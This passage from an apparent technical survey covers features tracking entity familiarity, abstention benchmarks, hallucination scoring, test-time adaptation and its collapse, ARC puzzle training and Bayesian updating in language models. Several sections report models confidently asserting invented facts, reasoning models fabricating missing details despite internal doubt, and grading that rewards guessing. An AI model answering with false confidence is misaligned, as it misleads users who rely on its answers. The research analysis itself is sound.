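Researchers have also looked for signs of missing knowledge inside the model. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something a person can name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified features that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film as one it can recall facts about.

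A feature that is active whenever the model declines to answer may not cause the refusal, since something else, such as the rarity of the name, could produce both. Researchers test this by changing the feature's strength while keeping the question the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. When Ferrando and colleagues did this, the intervention changed whether a chat model refused to answer. They had found the features in the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism. The features also disrupted a later step that normally carries facts about the name to the position where the model writes its answer.

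Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. By default, a group of features that favour "I can't answer" is active and the model declines, but features for familiar names can suppress this group. The name Michael Jordan activates these familiar-name features, so the model answers, but it declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name that does not activate them. According to the company's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, when the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model asserted quite consistently that he plays chess.

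A familiar name can have the same effect without any intervention, by suppressing the default of declining to answer even when the model has not stored the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one by other people. His name had suppressed the default, so the rest of the network produced a plausible title.

The features track whether the name is familiar. Familiarity usually goes together with knowing facts about the person, so the mechanism works most of the time, but it is likely to fail for people whose names appear often in the training data with few details. This plausibly explains some invented answers, though perhaps a minority. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and larger, newer models may work differently.

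### Tests of abstention

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training or leave out necessary information. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of a drug from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight. For the mathematics and science questions, the researchers often took a solvable problem and deleted everything before the final question.

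The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model could score perfectly by abstaining on every question, so a second measure is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

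Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights had similar average recall.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was lower even on mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate on solvable problems, and they often invented information missing from the questions. Letting one of these models write out more reasoning raised its accuracy further, but its abstention did not change on one set of questions and fell on another. The same test on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

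The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between models' internal states, which indicate that a problem can't be solved, and their answers, which don't. At least some of these failures therefore occur after the model has detected that the problem can't be solved. This may explain why simply telling models when to abstain helped. With those instructions, they abstained on more of the questions that called for it, and few of their abstentions were inappropriate.

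All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of reasoning training may also have changed, since developers can include unanswerable problems in that training.

### AA-Omniscience and current models

AA-Omniscience tests a narrower skill, recalling facts without search or other tools. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions from business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each has one short answer, such as a date or a name. The model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

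The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is the 10 wrong answers divided by the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, or 25%, although only 10% of all its responses are wrong.

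In fall 2026 the guessing rate varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, shows 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), guessed on 59% at maximum effort. But it also answers more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

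The table also includes older results from Jackson and colleagues and from The Decoder. The last column and the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
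| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku but gives about half as many wrong answers, though the comparison is rough because the October 2026 version of the test removed questions that had become too easy. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

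Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers to 70 questions and 60% to its answers to another 30, both accurately. If it answers everything, it gets 81 right and 19 wrong. All 19 failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declines the 30 doubtful questions, it gets 63 right and 7 wrong. It then has 37 failures, counting the 30 it declined, and the rate drops to 7/37, or 19%. The model's confidence estimates are the same in both cases, and only its threshold for answering has changed.

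The test's main score, the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In this example, the model that answers everything scores 62 despite its hallucination rate of 100%, while the model that declines the doubtful questions scores 56. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering at any confidence above 50% raises the expected score. This helps explain how Claude Fable 5.2 can have the best net score, 67, with a hallucination rate well above Gemini's. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch.

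Developers' own figures can differ greatly from these. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. OpenAI said it had corrected the page so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions the model was asked and what counted as a hallucination.

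### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that invented answers persist through the later stages of training because developers select and train models to score well on such tests, where a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

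They don't think that more tests of hallucination would solve this, because the other tests would still outweigh them. They want the established tests to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For t = 75%, this is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

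p · 1 − (1 − p) · 3 = 4p − 3

points from answering, and zero from declining. At 80% confidence it expects to gain 0.2 points, at 60% it expects to lose 0.6, and it breaks even at exactly 75%. For t = 90% the penalty would be 9 points.

Stating a confidence threshold lets testers measure self-knowledge separately from caution. They can ask the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, then check whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises and whether its remaining answers are accurate enough for each threshold. The AA-Omniscience prompt calls for confidence but does not specify a level, so each model in effect applies its own threshold.

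Several findings fit this account. GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models and AI judges, which may prefer detailed, confident text whether or not it is true. But this evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model otherwise identically, with grading that penalises wrong answers for only one of them, and compare how often they guess.

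### Objections to the remedy

Guessing is sometimes what the user wants. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, whereas someone given a wrong birthday may have no easy way to check it. This is a better argument for varying the penalty by task than for removing it. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm done, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the user and the application.

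A penalty for wrong answers also can't give a model self-knowledge it lacks. If a model is 95% confident in a popular mistake, it will answer whether the penalty is 3 points or 9. If it treats a familiar name as a sign that it knows the answer, harsher grading may make it decline more often without making it better at recognising when it lacks the fact. Changing the grading should help most where the model already has information about its uncertainty but fails to act on it, as the doubts in the reasoning models' text suggest.

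Changing the instructions is not enough either. DeepSeek-V3 made up three birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew, and GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on most of the questions it missed despite a similar instruction. The penalties would have to affect training as well as the final test.

### What short questions leave out

Most of these tests ask for one fact or pose one problem, but many requests to a chatbot are broader. If a model writes a biography containing 30 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the biography has only a 21% chance of containing no errors. It would be better for the model to leave out the doubtful claims or mark them as uncertain than to decline the request, since most of the biography would be accurate. A scoring scheme with only three categories, right, wrong and "I don't know", can't give proper credit for that. Kalai and colleagues list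 this among the limitations of their framework.

Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the leading models, so the rates probably overstate how often everyday questions get invented answers. But most users don't tell the model to decline when unsure, which may make guessing more common in practice than in the test.

AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, which many chatbots can use. Search reduces invented answers, but a model can still guess when it finds nothing useful, and grading that doesn't penalise wrong answers rewards this. A grader who has only the question and the answer will also miss some mistakes. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a model may give a correct answer about mobile phones, which the grader would mark as right.

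## Experiments with models that change their weights during use

Declining to answer protects the user but doesn't change the model, so if ice forms on a camera, the next picture will be just as hard to classify as the last. Test-time adaptation tries to improve the model during use by changing its weights. It has no correct labels to learn from, so each method needs another signal to show which changes are improvements. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, though researchers have since tried similar signals on language models.

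### What a fixed model loses

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, each at five levels of severity. These are all covariate shifts. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 classifier is 76.1% accurate on the clean photographs but only about 18% accurate on average at the highest severity. The classifier is 59% accurate when the photographs are too bright, but less than 3% accurate under impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

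Shifts that arise in real applications can be milder. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) tested models on data from later years than their training data. On satellite images from FMoW, which is part of the WILDS benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, the average error rose steadily but stayed within the allowed increase of about five percentage points. On portraits from American school yearbooks, it exceeded that limit. Because the models adapted during testing, these results don't measure exactly how much accuracy a fixed model would lose.

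### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the features at each stage on a standard scale. For a feature x, such a layer computes

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. In ordinary use, all four keep their values from training.

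Suppose a feature that responds to sharp edges had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. A value of 12 becomes (12 − 10)/2 = 1, so the edge counts as sharper than average. Fog weakens every edge, which lowers the feature's mean to 6 and its standard deviation to 1. The same edge now gives a value of 7, which the layer turns into (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, as if the edge were unusually weak. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from the foggy pictures restores the original result, (7 − 6)/1 = 1.

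This step alone raised ResNet-50's average accuracy at the highest severity from 18% to 32% in Sreeram and colleagues' tests. It added about 2 milliseconds to the 39 the network takes to process a batch of 64 pictures. But it lowered accuracy on pictures with defocus blur from 17.9% to 15.1%. It also needs a reasonably large and varied batch, because the mean and standard deviation of one or two pictures don't reliably reflect the conditions in general.

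### Test-time training on a second task

Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training in 2020. It uses a self-supervised task, which is one where the correct answers can be produced without human labels. For example, if a program rotates a picture by 90 degrees and a network predicts the rotation, the program can check the prediction because it already has the correct angle.

1. During training, the network learns both to classify pictures and to recognise how far a program has rotated them. The two tasks share the early layers.
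2. When a new picture arrives in use, the program makes rotated copies of it.
3. It adjusts the shared layers so that the network recognises these rotations better.
4. The network classifies the picture with the adjusted layers.

The answers in step 3 are always correct, but they are for a different task from the one the user cares about. A network might get better at telling which way up a dog is in a foggy photo without getting better at telling the dog from a cat. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) warns that too much progress on the orientation task could even interfere with recognising the animal.

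They also compared several methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to the small CIFAR-10 photographs. At the highest severity, test-time training lowered the error from 40.8% to 17.5%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics lowered it to 17.3% without a second task, so most of the gain seems to have been available from a simpler method.

### Tent and prediction entropy

Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, takes its signal from the classifier's own confidence. It measures the entropy of a prediction,

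H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c, so a confident prediction has low entropy. Tent processes a stream of batches as follows.

1. Compute μ and σ from the current batch, ignoring the values from training.
2. Classify the batch and output the answers.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions.
4. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers this average. Leave the other weights, more than 99% of the total, as they are.
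5. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often right and because corruption raises entropy. All the pictures share the same γ and β, so a change that helps with the clearer pictures may also help with the less clear ones.

Tent's entropy formula doesn't include the correct label. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, for an entropy of 0.67. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.33. The reduction is the same whether the picture shows a dog or a cat, so Tent can make the classifier more confident in a wrong answer.

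On average, the approach works well over short runs. Across all severities of ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 44.0% for Tent, against 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained to resist noise. At the highest severity, Sreeram and colleagues found an accuracy of 43% for Tent and 32% for recomputed statistics alone. Recomputing the statistics therefore accounts for more than half of Tent's gain over the fixed model.

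The usefulness of confidence as a signal depends on how accurate the initial predictions are. Wang and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits. Tent reduced its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the initial predictions in that test were wrong, so making them more confident was unlikely to help.

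### Equal entropy with unequal accuracy

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, found that the outcome depends partly on chance, even with a good starting model. They ran DeYO, a successor of Tent, five times on the same kind of blurred pictures, one picture at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so someone without labels would have had no basis for choosing the best of the five.

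Their remedy is to keep several sets of normalisation weights, adapt each one separately and combine the predictions. An extra term in the loss pushes the sets apart so that they don't converge to the same solution. The method improved accuracy by 2–3% with single pictures and by 3–4% when several kinds of corruption occurred together. Much of the gain with single pictures came from having several sets. With one type of network, plain ensembling was already 2.2% better than DeYO.

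Adaptation can also make a model's confidence estimates less reliable while its accuracy improves. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with one type of noise and measured the model's calibration error. The error tripled over the run. The conditions hadn't changed, so the overconfidence came from Tent's own updates.

Nam and colleagues estimate confidence from how stable a model's prediction is, rather than using the confidence the model reports. They slightly alter the brightness and contrast of a picture's early features 20 times and count how often the predicted class stays the same. If it stays the same 18 times, the initial confidence is 0.9. They then distort the content, which ought to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same in 4 of 20 distortions, they multiply the confidence by 1 − 0.2, giving 0.72.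 On CIFAR-10-C under steady conditions, this gave an average calibration error of 7.7%, compared with 13.8% for the best of the four older methods they tested. The method makes the confidence estimates more accurate but doesn't correct the predictions.

### Collapse over long runs

Early experiments usually restarted the model for each kind of corruption, but a deployed model might run for months without a restart. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test called Continually Changing Corruptions, or CCC, in which each run contains 7.5 million pictures. Every picture has two corruptions, and one gradually fades while the other grows. The runs come in three levels of difficulty. Press and colleagues say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation.

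| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips pictures whose predictions are uncertain or resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving the weights far from their original values. CoTTA restores a small random share of the weights to their original values at every step. RDumb, the method that Press and colleagues propose, runs ETA and restores all the original weights after every 1,000 batches.

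RDumb matched or beat every method in the comparison. EATA was close behind with ResNet-50 but collapsed on the medium level with another type of network. Recomputing the statistics, which involves no learning, did better on average than six of the seven earlier methods. An older test, a tenth as long, had given ETA an accuracy of 43.8% with no sign of trouble, so researchers could easily have concluded that the method was stable.

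Collapse typically ends with the model assigning nearly every picture to a few classes. A wrong but confident prediction changes the weights, the changed weights produce more such predictions, and these change the weights further. The output then barely tracks what is in front of the camera.

### Frozen teachers and better-timed resets

Many methods try to prevent collapse by keeping two copies of the model, known as the student and the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights follow a slow average of the student's:

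teacher ← β · teacher + (1 − β) · student.

β is usually 0.999. After n steps, the original weights' share of the teacher is βⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The student's mistakes gradually enter the teacher, and the student is then trained on teacher outputs that repeat them.

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested a teacher that never changes. On a single pass through the corruptions of ImageNet-C, freezing the teacher made little difference. With one training signal, accuracy was 27.3% with the averaged teacher and 28.8% with the frozen one. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, accuracy was 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, compared with 18.0% for a model that doesn't adapt.

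A slower average, with β = 0.9999, beat the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions in one comparison but fell far below it over 100. A developer who tunes β on a stream of one length may therefore choose a value that fails on a longer one. A frozen teacher avoids this problem, and it doesn't necessarily limit the student's accuracy. With a different training signal, the student became clearly more accurate than its teacher.

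Resets erase useful learning along with the mistakes. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) therefore reset only when the model seems close to collapse. They average the logits over a batch, apply softmax, and compute the negative entropy, Σ p_c · ln p_c. With 1,000 classes, this is −6.9 when the averaged prediction is spread evenly and 0 when it falls on a single class. If the value rises above its recent average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and the larger the rise, the more layers they reset.

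On the hard level of CCC, adaptive resets raised the accuracy of ROID, a strong 2024 method, from 12.5% to 22.2%, while periodic resets raised it only to 15.4%. When each corruption lasted for a random length of time, periodic resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard level, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. On the easy level, ROID's accuracy was between 49% and 52% with adaptive resets, periodic resets or none. RDumb's lesson therefore still holds for mild conditions, but better-timed resets help when conditions are severe or change unpredictably.

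This signal can't distinguish a collapsing model from one whose camera faces a kennel and records only dogs. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm. Lowering the threshold, which causes more unnecessary resets, improved accuracy in one test.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat periodic resets on every dataset and at every reset frequency. But the resets in that comparison were added to RoTTA, which does poorly on long runs. In Lim and colleagues' tests, RoTTA alone was 2.3% accurate on the easy level of CCC. In the same tests, PeTTA averaged 21.8% over the three levels, compared with 32.9% for ETA with periodic resets.

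### Mixed and correlated streams

A server that receives pictures from many cameras may get fog, noise and blur in the same batch. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a strong method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when different kinds of shift arrived mixed instead of one at a time.

To find out why, they ran Tent separately on each of the 15 corruptions and compared the directions in which the weights moved. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that two corruptions moved the weights in the same direction, and 0 that the directions were unrelated. The average was 0.69, but one corruption had a similarity of nearly zero with some of the others. A single update for a mixed batch is therefore a compromise that may suit none of the pictures. Fan and colleagues' method instead keeps several sets of normalisation weights, and a small extra network selects one set for each picture.

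The order of the pictures can also affect accuracy. Tent's accuracy collapsed when its inputs were strongly correlated, as noted in the discussion of recovery complexity, but correlation doesn't harm every method. When Lim and colleagues arranged a stream so that pictures of the same class tended to arrive together, ETA's accuracy stayed at 43.6%. ETA ignores pictures whose predictions resemble earlier ones, which probably protected it.

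A method built for one kind of stream can also fail on another. LAME was designed for correlated streams, and it did worse than no adaptation in all 240 of Sreeram and colleagues' comparisons, which used randomly ordered streams.

### Adaptation under time limits

Those comparisons also limit how long the model can take. Most tests hold back the next batch until the model has finished adapting, but a video camera keeps producing images. Sreeram and colleagues simulated a stream in which a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, just enough time for an ordinary prediction. If the model is still processing an earlier batch, it misses the new one, and every picture in the missed batch counts as a failure.

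| Method | Accuracy without a time limit | Time per batch | Correct and on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 38.7 ms | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.7% | 41.1 ms | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 97.1 ms | 16.6% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 97.7 ms | 18.7% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 160.1 ms | 11.5% |

Tent could process only 41% of the batches in the time available. It classified those more accurately than the fixed model would have, but not by enough to make up for the ones it missed. CMF, the best method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without a time limit, came first in just 29 of the 240 timed comparisons. With four times as long between batches, the ranking was nearly the same as without a limit, so the time limit is more of a problem for busy systems.

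Sreeram and colleagues also limited adaptation to one second of extra computation, as a drone might to save its battery, and then froze the weights. Five of the six methods that learn by gradient steps dropped to 0.1% accuracy after freezing, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Their normalisation statistics had not had time to settle. The sixth, SHOT-IM, had kept the statistics from training and stayed at 32%. An engineer who stops adaptation partway therefore can't assume that the model will keep its gains.

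### Monitoring risk without labels

Since adaptation can fail without any visible sign, an operator would like an alarm that works without labels. Schirmer and colleagues developed one that needs 1,000 labelled examples from the original conditions. It flags a prediction as uncertain when the top probability is below a threshold, and uses the bound

error in use ≥ (share flagged in use) − (share of original examples flagged although the answer was right).

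Suppose the model got 20% of the original examples wrong, and the operator will tolerate 25%. The monitor also flagged 6% of the original examples even though the model had got them right. If the monitor now flags 40% of the new inputs, at least 34% of the answers should be wrong. That is above the 25% limit, so the monitor raises the alarm. The real method also allows for sampling error, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which was 20% in the experiments.

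The bound assumes that any increase in correct answers flagged by mistake, compared with the original level, is at least matched by wrong answers that the monitor misses. Tent could break this assumption because it makes the model more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer mistakes. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use the 1,000 stored examples to choose a new threshold for each updated model.

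The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on severely noisy pictures. It raised none on unchanged pictures or on the satellite images, where the error remained tolerable. When the researchers deliberately made Tent collapse with a very large learning rate, the monitor detected that too. These results are better than one might expect from a method that relies on the failing model's own confidence, and the stored examples probably explain much of the success.

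The monitor was much less effective for methods that adapt only the last layer, until Schirmer and colleagues replaced confidence with a distance between features. An operator also can't check the assumption without labels from the new conditions. The monitor makes unnoticed failures less likely, but someone should still label a sample of the new inputs from time to time.

### Training a model on a single puzzle

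Language models can also change their weights during use, sometimes for a single task. The best-known tests of this use ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two collections of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one grid into another. The solver must work out the rule from a few example pairs, typically three, and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed.

Akyürek and colleagues described one way to train on such a puzzle in 2024.

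1. Hide the second grid of one pair and treat it as a practice question, with the other pairs as examples.
2. Do the same for each pair, and make further questions by rotating or reflecting the grids.
3. Train the model on these questions.
4. Answer the real question, then discard the changes to the weights.

Each puzzle includes the correct grids for its practice questions, so training on them corrects a wrong prediction instead of making the model more confident in it. This is a much better signal than entropy, though the model may still learn a rule that fits all the examples and fails on the new grid.

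*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits test-time training for the top scores in the ARC competitions of 2024 and 2025. The leading open-source entry of 2024 scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. These scores don't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the entries combined test-time training with other techniques, and NVARC relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. A proper control would use the same model, prior training and number of attempts, but keep the weights frozen.

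CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, comes closer to isolating the effect. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, so it can't draw on similar puzzles from earlier training, and everything specific to the task comes from training during use. However, its designers did build useful assumptions into the network's structure. The network has 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

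A model can score high on ARC-AGI-2 without changing its weights. Chollet and colleagues describe a program that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its answers, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. By February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at about $14 per puzzle. These systems are far larger and more expensive than the competition entries, so comparing their scores doesn't show which approach learns more from a given puzzle.

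### Majority votes as a training signal

Most questions don't come with solved examples, but a model can learn from agreement among its own answers instead. Niu and colleagues list this agreement among the signals that can turn extra computation into learning. The model answers a question many times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the responses that match it.

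This signal has the same weakness as Tent's. Suppose a model answers "12" to a mathematics problem 60% of the time and "15" the other 40%. Because "12" is the majority answer, training might raise its share to 90%. The entropy of the answers would then fall from 0.67 to 0.33, as it did for the dog and the cat. Accuracy on this problem would rise from 60% to 90% if 12 is correct, but fall from 40% to 10% if 15 is correct.

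The average can still improve. If the majority answer is right on 70 of 100 such problems, a single answer is correct 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the time before training and 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% afterwards. But on the other 30 problems, the model has become more confident and less accurate. If the majority answer had been right on only 40 problems, average accuracy would have fallen from 48% to 42%. Similarly, in the experiments on digits, Tent helped a network that was mostly right and harmed one that was mostly wrong.

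A fair test should therefore compare the trained model with a majority vote of the untrained one, which gets 70 of the 100 problems right in the first example. Beating a single answer from the untrained model may only show that the trained model can reproduce the vote with less computation. Training has done more than that if the trained model beats the vote or does better on new problems. This can happen because a method that training reinforces on problems where the majority is right may carry over to others.

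### Models that write their own training data

A model can also train on material it has written. SOAR, which Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer entered in the 2025 ARC competition, has a language model write programs to solve the puzzles, then trains the model on the record of its own search. Chollet and colleagues report that SOAR improved open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52% without human-written solutions.

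The results depend heavily on how the training material is checked. A computer can run a program on a puzzle's example grids and compare the output with the correct grids, so the check doesn't rely on the model's own assessment. If a model instead writes study notes on a medical article and trains on them, any mistake in the notes about the dose will enter its weights too. Training the same model directly on the article would help show whether a better score came from the notes or from the article alone.

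Some models designed for long texts update part of their weights as they read. They predict the next word, compare it with the actual word, and adjust. Unlike a majority vote, this signal changes with the text, so the model receives a different correction if the laboratory report gives 5 mg of lead instead of 3.2 mg. But the signal rewards predicting the text even if the text is false. The natural control is a model of the same size that reads the same text with fixed weights. Both models then answer questions about facts that appear only in that text.

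### How closely the tests resemble real use

The image experiments show that adaptation can recover a good part of the accuracy lost to covariate shift, at least when the initial predictions are fairly good and the run is short. However, their test streams differ from real ones. CCC reaches millions of images only by repeatedly cropping, flipping and corrupting the same 50,000 photographs. Its classes are also evenly balanced, whereas most cameras record some classes more often than others. Sreeram and colleagues restart each method whenever the corruption changes, but a deployed system usually gets no signal when that happens.

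Researchers also use labels to choose settings such as the learning rate and the time between resets. Press and colleagues chose their interval of 1,000 batches on a separate set of corruptions, and Lim and colleagues tuned their method on a small part of the hard level of CCC. An operator with no labels from the new conditions has to use settings chosen on other data, which may not suit those conditions. There is some reason to expect that they will, since Lim and colleagues used the same settings on all their datasets.

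Newer tests are more varied. Fan and colleagues mix corrupted photographs with drawings, sketches and pictures chosen to fool classifiers, and one version also includes ordinary photographs to check that the model can still classify them. But in all these streams, every picture belongs to a class the model learned. A system that adapts in the open world also needs a detector to keep pictures from other classes, such as the airplane, out of its updates, and the detector would have to keep working as the weights change.

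## Experiments on how language models update on evidence in the prompt

A language model can also respond to new information while its weights stay fixed, if someone puts the information in the prompt. Belief updating means changing the probability of a claim when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or just 3. The rule is

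odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose a water sample has a 20% chance of containing lead, and a quick test comes out positive for 90% of samples with lead and 15% of samples without it. A positive result is six times as likely if the sample contains lead, so it raises the odds of lead from 0.25 to 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

The ratio on the right is called the Bayes factor. The weight of evidence is its logarithm, measured in decibans:

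weight = 10 · log₁₀(Bayes factor).

A weight of w decibans multiplies the odds by 10^(w/10), so ten decibans multiply them by ten and three roughly double them. The positive test provides 7.8 decibans, and a second, independent positive test would add another 7.8. Starting from even odds, 4.37 decibans give odds of 2.74, or a probability of 73%, and 1.39 decibans give odds of 1.38, or 58%.

### Coin flips

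With most real evidence, nobody knows the two probabilities in the ratio. Researchers therefore often test models on coin flips, where they can compute the right answer. If every bias of the coin is equally probable at the start, then after k heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips of coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often predicted heads or tails with near certainty.

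The same prediction can rest on different amounts of evidence. One head in two coin flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a prediction of 50% for heads on the next flip. After one more head, the first prediction should rise to 60% and the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the prediction a belief's "content" and the equivalent number of flips behind it the belief's "weight". They measured content and weight separately in nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters.

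1. Give the model evidence about a coin, either as a list of 64 outcomes or as a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would treat these as the same.
2. Ask for a prediction, either the number of heads in the next 100 flips or the probability of heads on the next one.
3. Add the same 16 new flips, of which 25% or 75% are heads, and ask again.
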